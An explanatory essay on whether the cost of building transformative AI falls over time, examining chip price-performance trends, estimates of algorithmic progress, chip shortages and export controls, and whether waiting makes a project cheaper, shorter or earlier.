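# Whether transformative AI gets cheaper to build over time, and whether waiting pays

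## The argument that waiting makes the project cheaper

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, through a very long series of calculations on data, until the model does its task well. The cost of reaching any given level of performance has fallen quickly. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

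Suppose an organization wants to build an AI system far beyond anything that exists. The argument for waiting is that in a few years, chipmakers will have made chips better and cheaper and other researchers will have improved the methods, so the project should cost less and take less time. In some versions of the argument, it would even finish before a project that started now.

The reasoning matters as much to people who want to restrain AI as to people who want to build it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement under which rival countries pause work on frontier AI, the most capable models at the time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly cheats needs less time to reach the level where the others stopped, and they have less time to respond. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises a related worry that developers could one day train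 dangerous models on clusters of chips so small that nobody monitors them.

### What is getting cheaper

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly this way and then in more detail. Under the detailed definition, AI would qualify if it could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker. It would also qualify if it could replace human scientists in developing a technology that went on to drive a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky conceded that even the detailed definition was far from precise. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*,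 added that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, usually by imagining a much smaller change. There is no agreed test for whether someone has built transformative AI, which complicates any argument about its price.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have now likely passed 10^26 FLOP. FLOPS is a different unit that measures speed in operations per second. By the conversion in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a machine that runs at one petaFLOPS (10^15 operations a second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP. The cost of a run depends mainly on its total FLOP, while its length depends on that total divided by the speed.

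The most striking price falls in recent discussion are for inference, which means running a trained model rather than training it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. These are prices for answers from models that are already trained, so a project that still has to train its model cannot use the 13-fold figure to budget for training.

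Two trends affect training costs. One is rising price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. The other is algorithmic progress, the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability as methods or data improve. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, prefers the name "software progress" because much of the gain may come from data rather than algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the two trends together because each reduces the hardware a developer needs for a given capability.

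*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as a fall in the compute that a fixed capability requires and as a rise in the capability that a fixed amount of compute delivers. Pilz and colleagues draw the same distinction in dollars. Their "access effect" lets more people afford a given level of performance, and their "performance effect" gives everyone more performance for the same money. The case for waiting relies on the access effect, but anyone who keeps spending in the meantime benefits from the performance effect.

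Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has first reached it. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods raise the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. Scher (2025) separates the two in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and explains why they can run at different speeds. A follower can train on data that the stronger model generates, and also knows that the goal is attainable, which the pioneer did not. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because an analyst needs only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure frontier progress, an analyst must estimate what would have happened if someone had used the old methods on a far larger scale.

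Even with the terms settled, "how much have algorithms improved since 2020?" has two possible answers. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that we can measure either how much extra compute the old methods would need to match the new results, or how much less compute the new methods need to match the old results. The two numbers need not be equal. Someone who waits in order to save money on a known result needs the second number, but people often quote the first as if it were the same.

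### The cost of one training run

Pilz and colleagues describe training as a chain with two links. Dollars buy FLOP, at a rate that price-performance sets, and FLOP produce performance, at a rate that algorithms set. Reading the chain backwards from a desired performance gives the cost:

cost of the run = FLOP required ÷ FLOP per dollar

If hardware improves by a factor *h* each year, a dollar buys *h* times as many FLOP after one year. If algorithms improve by a factor *a* each year, the run needs *a* times fewer FLOP. The numerator shrinks while the denominator grows, so the yearly gains multiply, and after *t* years

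cost after *t* years = cost today ÷ (*h* × *a*)^*t*

In a purely illustrative case, a training run needs 10^28 FLOP and a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, so the run costs $10 billion. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, the cost falls 3.9-fold a year. After three years the run needs 27 times fewer FLOP and each dollar buys about 2.2 times as many, so the cost falls 59-fold, to about $169 million. If algorithms instead improve 10-fold a year, the cost falls 13-fold a year, to about $4.6 million after three years.

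| Years of waiting | Hardware alone (1.3-fold a year) | With algorithms at 3-fold | With algorithms at 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $7.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $769 million |
| 2 | $5.9 billion | $657 million | $59 million |
| 3 | $4.6 billion | $169 million | $4.6 million |

Better hardware only roughly halves the cost in three years. Almost all the other savings come from algorithms, whose rate of improvement nobody knows well. The rates in the slower case are close to Epoch AI's estimates of 1.35-fold a year for hardware and 3-fold for algorithms. Ho's best guess for algorithms is now 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The formula puts the cost of the $10 billion run after three years at $569 million at the low end of that interval and about $36,000 at the high end. Most organizations couldn't pay the first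 sum, but a hobbyist could pay the second. A result as low as $36,000 is probably reason to doubt that such a rate could hold for three years running, or for a system of any size.

The formula also assumes constant rates, but prices in this field do not always fall at a constant rate. Roodman and Bye found that the price of running models at a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline in training costs slows in the same way, compounding the early rate over several years will overstate the saving.

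The formula also gives the cost of one training run rather than a whole project. It leaves out failed runs, experiments, data and salaries. Pilz and colleagues warn that access to a great deal of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, since training at scale takes skilled engineers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers all of the company's computing, including serving customers.

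### Six premises

To get from falling costs to the advice to wait, one needs something like the following:

1. Computing gets cheaper.
2. A given capability needs less of it as time passes.
3. A project that starts late can use these savings.
4. The savings apply to a capability that nobody has yet reached.
5. They continue while the project waits.
6. A cheaper project also finishes sooner.

Copying last year's best model cheaply requires only some of these conditions, namely that computing gets cheaper, requirements fall and latecomers can share in the gains. A project to build transformative AI requires all of them, because there is no earlier model to copy and because waiting is supposed to make the project faster as well as cheaper.

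Few people dispute that chips and algorithms have both improved, but it is less clear whether an outsider can benefit from these gains. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Some large developers also design their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than outsiders pay. A latecomer without access to the best methods has to rediscover them, hire someone who knows them, or do without. Its own value of *a* will therefore be lower than the one analysts compute for the industry.

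The step to an unreached capability is, to my mind's eye of any skeptic, the widest one.

Most measured rates of algorithmic progress, including the ImageNet example, describe how quickly it gets cheaper to match a result that someone has already achieved. Nobody has trained transformative AI, so nobody knows how many FLOP it takes with today's methods, which is the numerator the cost formula needs. Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, such as a model's error on a set of test data, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the real world. Performance rises smoothly with compute, whereas capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. Transformative AI is defined by its capabilities, so the cost formula suits it less well than it suits a performance target.

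Waiting also saves money only if someone keeps developing better methods, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses that researchers need compute for the experiments in which they develop and check new methods. One organization can wait while others do this work, but if everyone waits, the savings may be much smaller.

### Cheaper, shorter, earlier

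The last premise contains an unstated step from money to time. People who say that waiting pays may mean the project will cost less, take less time once it begins, or finish earlier. These are different claims, and one can be true without the others.

In the illustration with the 3-fold rate, if the $10 billion run would take one year starting today, the same result would cost $169 million three years later. A developer could spend that money on a small cluster and run it for a full year, which would make the project far cheaper but no shorter. Or the developer could rent computing at the original rate of $10 billion a year and finish in about six days for the same $169 million, provided that the work can spread over so many chips at once and that someone will rent them out for a week. A developer that has to buy its chips would need something like the full $10 billion to go that fast.

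Neither version finishes earlier than a run that starts today, which takes a year. The run that starts in three years finishes in three years and six days at best. However fast progress is, a three-year wait can't bring forward the finish of a project that would have taken only one year. Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if it shortens the project by more than the length of the wait, which is possible only if the project would otherwise take longer than the wait.

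In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out this kind of balance for single training runs and concluded that runs longer than 14 or 15 months would lose out to runs that start later, on better hardware and with better algorithms. But a whole project also needs time to build data centers, hire people and find out which ideas work, and cheaper FLOP may do little to speed up any of that.

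## How fast computing power gets cheaper

Computing power is getting cheaper, but its price is falling much more slowly than the price of using AI models has fallen recently, and the fall differs between buyers. This is the easiest of the six premises to check, because chips have prices and manufacturers publish how fast they run.

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. In 2022 Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated for Epoch AI that GPU speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, put the rate for leading data-center chips slightly lower. At 30% a year, the price of a given amount of computation takes about 8.8 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.3) to fall to a tenth.

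In Epoch AI's newer estimate, computing power gets cheaper faster. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, the price of a given amount of computing performance falls tenfold in 5.8 years.

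| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | GPUs, by speed per dollar | 33% | 8.2 |
| Rahman | Leading data-center chips | 30% | 8.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 49% | 5.8 |

Figures that show faster improvement often leave out price. Under "Huang's law", named after the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, performance doubles every 1.08 years, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list this as a trend in speed, not speed per dollar.

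The newer rate makes a modest difference to the $10 billion training run in the earlier illustration. Three years of hardware progress would cut its cost to about $3 billion at 49% a year, compared with $4.6 billion at 30%. Without better algorithms, cutting the cost to $100 million would take between 11 and 12 years at the faster rate and more than 17 at the slower one.

It is hard to say which rate a planner should use, because the recent rate comes from only twelve quarters of data, and one change of chip generation dominates them. But Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, with the P100 of 2016, and finds it about 37 times more cost-effective. That is an improvement of roughly 49% a year over nine years, so the recent rate may not be an anomaly. However, part of the nine-year gain came from adding circuits specialized for the matrix arithmetic that neural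 networks use, which chipmakers can introduce only once.

Computing power per dollar also improves unevenly, mostly when a new generation of chips arrives. It grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Older chips hardly got cheaper. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100, the standard Nvidia chip before Blackwell, at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. A developer who waited a year from early 2023 would have got a few percent more computing power for the same money, while one who waited from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 would have got more than twice as much.

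### What the price of a chip leaves out

The number of FLOP a dollar buys depends on a chip's price and speed, how long it lasts, and how much of its capacity is used. Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it ran at 40% of that peak for four years, it would perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or nearly 2 × 10^18 for each dollar of its $26,000 price. Halving either the lifetime or the utilization would halve the FLOP per dollar. Including the cost of servers, buildings and electricity would also lower the figure.

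Someone who rents computing pays for all of these at once. Spread over four years, $26,000 comes to 74 cents an hour, and anything a renter pays above that has to cover the rest of the data center and the owner's profit. Rental prices also respond immediately to scarcity, so an owner can charge more for a chip this month than last month even though the chip cost the same. The rental price matters for a project that needs a great deal of computing for one week, while the purchase price matters more for a state that builds its own data centers.

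Even the purchase price depends on who is buying. On Epoch AI's measure, a dollar that Google spent in late 2025 on its own TPU v6e chip bought almost six times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. But Google gets its chips from manufacturing partners at close to production cost, while most other buyers pay Nvidia's relatively high margin. Epoch AI warns that its method makes chips like Google's look cheaper than they would likely be for an outside buyer. The estimated price also depends on what hardware is counted. Epoch AI's earlier method divided the price of a whole eight-GPU server by eight, which included the cost of connecting the chips. The newer estimate covers only the chip or module.

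Estimates also differ in how they treat the precision of the arithmetic. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, which keeps about seven decimal places, or in 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which keeps fewer but lets the chip work faster. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed so that old and new chips are comparable. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that specialized 16-bit arithmetic runs about ten times faster than 32-bit, a gain that a 32-bit measure misses. The 49% estimate multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision scores no better than before. Yet a developer who learns to train at lower precision does save money. Those savings can't keep growing for long, because there are only three halvings between 32 bits and 4.

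### Why counting FLOP can miss real gains

All of these measures count arithmetic, but a chip's speed often depends more on how fast it can read from memory. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read from memory the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can move 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes just under a millisecond, however many users share it.

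With few users, the processors finish the arithmetic for each pass early and sit idle waiting for the memory. For requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 simultaneous users per rack. Below that number, a chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would not serve users any faster. The GB300 rack comes close to this case. It can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 rack and has more memory, but it moves data no faster. Comparing chips by FLOP count can therefore overstate an improvement as well as miss one.

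*Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026), a November report from Epoch AI, compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their FLOP per second. According to the summary of its results in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), one GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, but only 2.5 times the speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Links account for part of the gap. Chips connected in groups of 72 had about 1.9 times the modeled capacity per chip of similar chips in groups of eight.

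Tests on real machines give similar results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replays recordings of coding agents at work and counts how many agents a system can serve at once without falling below set speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a chip of the H100's generation.

These numbers depend heavily on how the machine is used. According to Nexithon Technologies, a rack of Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, produced about 48,900 tokens a second when it handled 1,536 requests at once. The same type of system produced only about 800 when it handled five, but each user got an answer five times as fast. The numbers also depend on the equipment around the chips. The companies WEKA and Nebius got 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour from one server by adding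 shared storage, because the chips had to recompute less of what they had already processed.

FLOP per dollar is a fair guide to how much newer hardware saves when a model trains on existing text, because the chips process many tokens in parallel and arithmetic is more likely to be the limit. But developers also train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the successes, which requires the model to write long outputs, just as it does in use. The larger that share of the work, the more a FLOP count understates the savings from newer hardware.

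### More computing and cheaper computing

In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li combined the index with data on chip sales. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures are totals, which rise whenever someone buys more chips at any price, so they don't measure how fast prices fell. The ratio between them is relevant to price because it shows that each unit of 8-bit computing became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. If that gain came on top of a 49% yearly improvement in price-performance, running agents on new hardware would get a little over 2.5 times cheaper a year. This figure is rough because the two estimates count computation differently.

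The same caution applies to other growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In Epoch AI's sales table, the total performance of the chips sold in a quarter rose about 40-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. Most of the growth came from higher spending, and an organization that waits on a fixed budget gets none of that part.

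### Shortage

All that spending has not satisfied demand. In its May 2026 study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the requests. Demand might have been between 200 million and 4 billion. These ranges overlap too much to show whether a shortage already existed. But demand seemed to be growing about 10-fold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, so the study predicted that access to the most capable models would get more expensive. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as exceeding supply, at prices of tens of thousands of dollars a chip.

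Through 2025, a chip shortage seems to have kept prices up, but computation still got cheaper. By the end of that year, the GB300 offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100. An H100 would have had to sell for about $11,000 to match it, but Epoch AI puts its price for that year at $26,000. Such a high price would make sense if buyers could not get all the new chips they wanted. The evidence is weak, though, because H100s and H200s made up only about 1% of spending in the last quarter of the year, so hardly anyone was still paying that price.

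It is harder to tell whether scarcity then pushed prices up in 2026, because Epoch AI's series ends in 2025. The series also gives each chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for the whole period, so it would not show a growing premium on the GB300. The May study's prediction, moreover, was about what users pay for access to models, which can rise even while the hardware becomes better value.

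A premium could shrink or erase the gain from waiting. Suppose that over a year, new chips improve by 49% in performance per dollar at normal prices, but a shortage adds a third to the price of every chip. The gain from waiting falls to 12%. If the shortage adds 49%, the gain disappears. A rival who bought early can keep running its chips at the old cost or rent them out at the new rates. If factories catch up or demand slumps instead, the buyer who waited gets the normal improvement and a discount.

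The next generation may be good enough to outweigh a premium. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports Nvidia measurements in which Vera Rubin ran agents at up to 35 times lower cost per token than the GB300. Nvidia sells both systems, and this figure is its best case for one kind of work. Even a tenth of that improvement, or 3.5 times, would equal about three years of progress at 49% a year. A buyer who waited for Vera Rubin would also have to compete with other buyers to get enough of it.

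### Buyers under export controls

A state subject to export controls cannot choose freely among the world's chips. The clearest example is China, to which the United States restricts sales of advanced chips. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, gives about a third of the H100's performance per dollar on Epoch AI's measure. By the third quarter of 2025, it gave about a seventh of the GB300's. The measure counts only arithmetic, so the H20 may compare less badly at running models, where memory matters more. From early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, average performance per dollar across all buyers improved about 2.4-fold. A buyer limited to the H20 would have gained nothing by waiting unless the chip's price fell, which Epoch AI's measure would not show because it uses a fixed price.

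Export controls also limit the number of chips sold, which price series don't show. Spending on the H20 peaked at $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and fell to $0.2 billion in the third, and the chip no longer appeared in the sales table in the fourth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

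Some Chinese buyers have found ways around the limits. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, which requires no imports. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

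That leaves domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites used their chips equally well, a training run that took Colossus 2 one month would take Horinger about 14 months, close to the longest run that Sevilla and colleagues thought worth starting. More money would shorten the run only if Huawei could make more chips. For a state in this position, the useful forecast is how fast its own factories will improve, and the 49% a year that buyers elsewhere enjoyed is little help in predicting that.

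## How fast the computation needed for a given capability falls

Better methods have reduced the training compute for a given capability faster than better chips have reduced the price of computing, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* puts their range at 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, then after three years at 3-fold it would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a month's work for 350 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. After three years at 60-fold it would take 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 would finish in about 32 hours at the same utilization. The whole range supports the second premise, that a given capability needs less computing as time passes, but it is so wide that it is hard to plan a budget with.

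### Two ways to measure the fall

Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the simpler approach "lines on a graph". An analyst picks a score on some test, finds the first model that reached it, and looks for later models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate at which the compute needed falls. If it falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in a year, the rate is 10-fold per year.

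This approach requires few assumptions about how compute produces capability. But it leaves out most models, so a line may have only two or three points, and two records close together can give an absurd rate. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

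The other approach fits an equation to many models at once. A simple version is

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how strongly capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods at a given date. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). The analyst can use far more of the data this way, but has to assume that the equation has the right form. The result is also very sensitive to *k*. With Δ*b* at 0.3, a *k* of 0.20 gives a fall of 4.5-fold a year, and a *k* of 0.12 gives 12-fold.

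### The older estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Given five guesses per photograph, AlexNet named the right object in 79.1% of the ImageNet test photographs. For each later design, they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images it had to process in training to reach that accuracy. They retrained most of the models themselves. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. Most of the gain came from faster learning, since the newer design needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass.

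Even in this controlled comparison, the estimate depends on when training stopped. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of test and target score matters even more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that it can change such estimates about tenfold. An old method can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so new methods seem to save little. But the old method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a very hard score, in which case analysts would attribute nearly all the improvement to the new methods.

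The rate also differs by task. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a new design for translating English into French matched a design from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a fall of about 4-fold a year. For the board game Go, the compute needed to match a champion program fell 8-fold in one year.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well a model predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula in which prediction errors shrink steadily as the model gets more weights and more training text. They then let each weight and each word of text count for more every year, at rates fitted to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text,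 so the two yearly gains multiply.

On this estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year). When Ho later updated the data, the interval widened to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho and colleagues also warned against extending the trend over long periods. The trend implies a total reduction of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold reduction.

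The result is usually rounded to 3-fold a year. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length. Post-training has improved a great deal since 2023, so the pre-training rate probably understates how fast the total computation needed has been falling recently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its figure for algorithmic efficiency from research published in 2024.

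### Three estimates from 2025

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from many tests into one scale of capability and then uses the equation with *k* and *b*. To find *k*, it compares large and small models from the same family, trained with the same methods and data, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The main analysis uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and gets an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year.

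That figure depends heavily on Llama 3.1, the third family. The first two generations of Llama imply that the computation needed falls 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. The combined uncertainty runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 result as more suspect but reports no strong reason to drop it.

Its other methods give estimates that cover most of the range in between. Estimating *k* from all the models, rather than within families, gives about 3-fold. That is probably too low, because the models with the most compute also tend to have better methods, so the estimate attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute. A regression of capability on compute and date gives 20-fold. Lines through record-setting models give a median of 10-fold, with individual lines ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

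*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time. The evaluation group METR measures these horizons, using the time skilled people take on a task as its length. Within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ten times as much training compute went with a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The paper calculates how much extra compute it would have taken to lengthen horizons as fast as they grew, subtracts the actual growth in compute, and credits the rest to better methods.

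The remainder was about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. This estimate includes gains from post-training, and a time horizon is a better indicator of useful work than skill at predicting words. Its weakness is again its equivalent of *k*, which comes from only two families.

Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training compute needed for a given capability fell, using models from 2023 to 2025. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's database, and capability is measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten tests. For scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached the score with record-low compute. The median of the twelve lines is a 16-fold fall per year. A weighted mean, which favors scores where the lines seemed more reliable, is 57-fold,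 which Scher rounds to 60.

The mean of 57 is higher than the median of 16 largely because of one line, for a score of 45, where the compute needed seems to have fallen about 30,000-fold a year. Without that line, the mean with the same weights is about 25-fold. The median is therefore the better guide, though it is still several times faster than most estimates from fitted equations.

### Two Qwen models

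As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion weights, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so it needed

6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Scher added 10% for post-training, which is probably generous, and arrived at 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so each token takes much less arithmetic. Scher estimates its training compute at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one-eleventh of the older model's. Yet the newer model scores higher when it reasons at length before answering.

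An 11-fold fall in seven and a half months is equivalent to about 47-fold a year. The same fall would take 7.1 months at Scher's rate of 57-fold a year, 10.4 months at the median rate of 16-fold, and more than two years at 3-fold. This pair of models fits the fast estimates better. The true fall may be larger, because the newer model outperformed the older one.

However, the newer model costs more to run. It generated about 60 million tokens to complete the tests in the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates the cost at about $38, compared with $3.40. So part of its advantage came from spending more on inference. But that can't explain the whole saving, because the base models (the versions before most of the post-training) have very similar abilities.

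A single pair of models can show that a fall this fast is possible, but not that it is typical. Scher chose these two partly because both were among the most efficient models of their time. Comparing the earlier model with a less efficient successor would have given a lower rate.

### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher also predicted that by the same date in 2026, some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 20 times less. The 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a reduction of 200-fold to 2-fold. The central guess was 20-fold rather than 57-fold because Scher also took account of other researchers' slower estimates.

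One critic of the method instead forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fall of about 13-fold, with a range from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. So the critic disagreed much more with the method than with its forecast for the coming year.

It is unclear whether the forecast came true. Checking it requires a model's score on the version of the index that Scher used and a good estimate of the model's training compute. Scher expected the tests in the index to change over time, and many developers keep their training compute secret.

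Even a clear result might not have settled much, because Scher's interval included both a 3-fold fall in compute, to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a 60-fold fall, to 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The critic's narrower range allowed a slightly better test, since it excluded the 3-fold fall.

### Reasons to doubt the fast estimates

Scher's lines have between two and eight models each, and they are not independent, because four of them start from GPT-4. Critics worried more about the spread of the results than the number of models. When Scher used only the most reliable compute figures, the lines ranged from 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold a year, and a method whose results vary that much may not be measuring anything stable. Scher replied that no single figure deserves much trust, but that most of the lines are still steeper than 3-fold a year. In the main analysis, eleven of the twelve are. That seems a fair defense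 of the claim that catching up has become faster than 3-fold a year, but not of the 60-fold figure.

A few unusual models can also distort a line. If the first model to reach a score used compute wastefully, the next one will make progress look very fast. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so with far less compute, a difference too large to come from a week of improvement in methods. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold.

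Errors in the compute figures can distort the later end of the line, because the method always looks for the lowest figure and so tends to pick up models whose compute is listed as too low. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a fall of about 200-fold a year because the database listed far too little compute for a couple of models. The method also misses efficient models whose developers don't publish enough for anyone to estimate their compute. If OpenAI's o1 had been in the data, for example, it might have replaced Grok 3 as the first model at its level, and the line would have started lower. But gaps in the data can also hide efficient later models, and one critic expected the gaps to make the estimated fall too slow more often than too fast.

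Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make scores rise faster than real ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for this by comparing nine tests on which leading developers report results with ten on which they don't. Models seemed more capable on the reported tests by about a fifth of a year's progress, a difference that could have been due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would miss tuning that raises scores on both sets of tests without helping with real work. Ho thinks the problem justifies only slightly more doubt about the fast rates, because models apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

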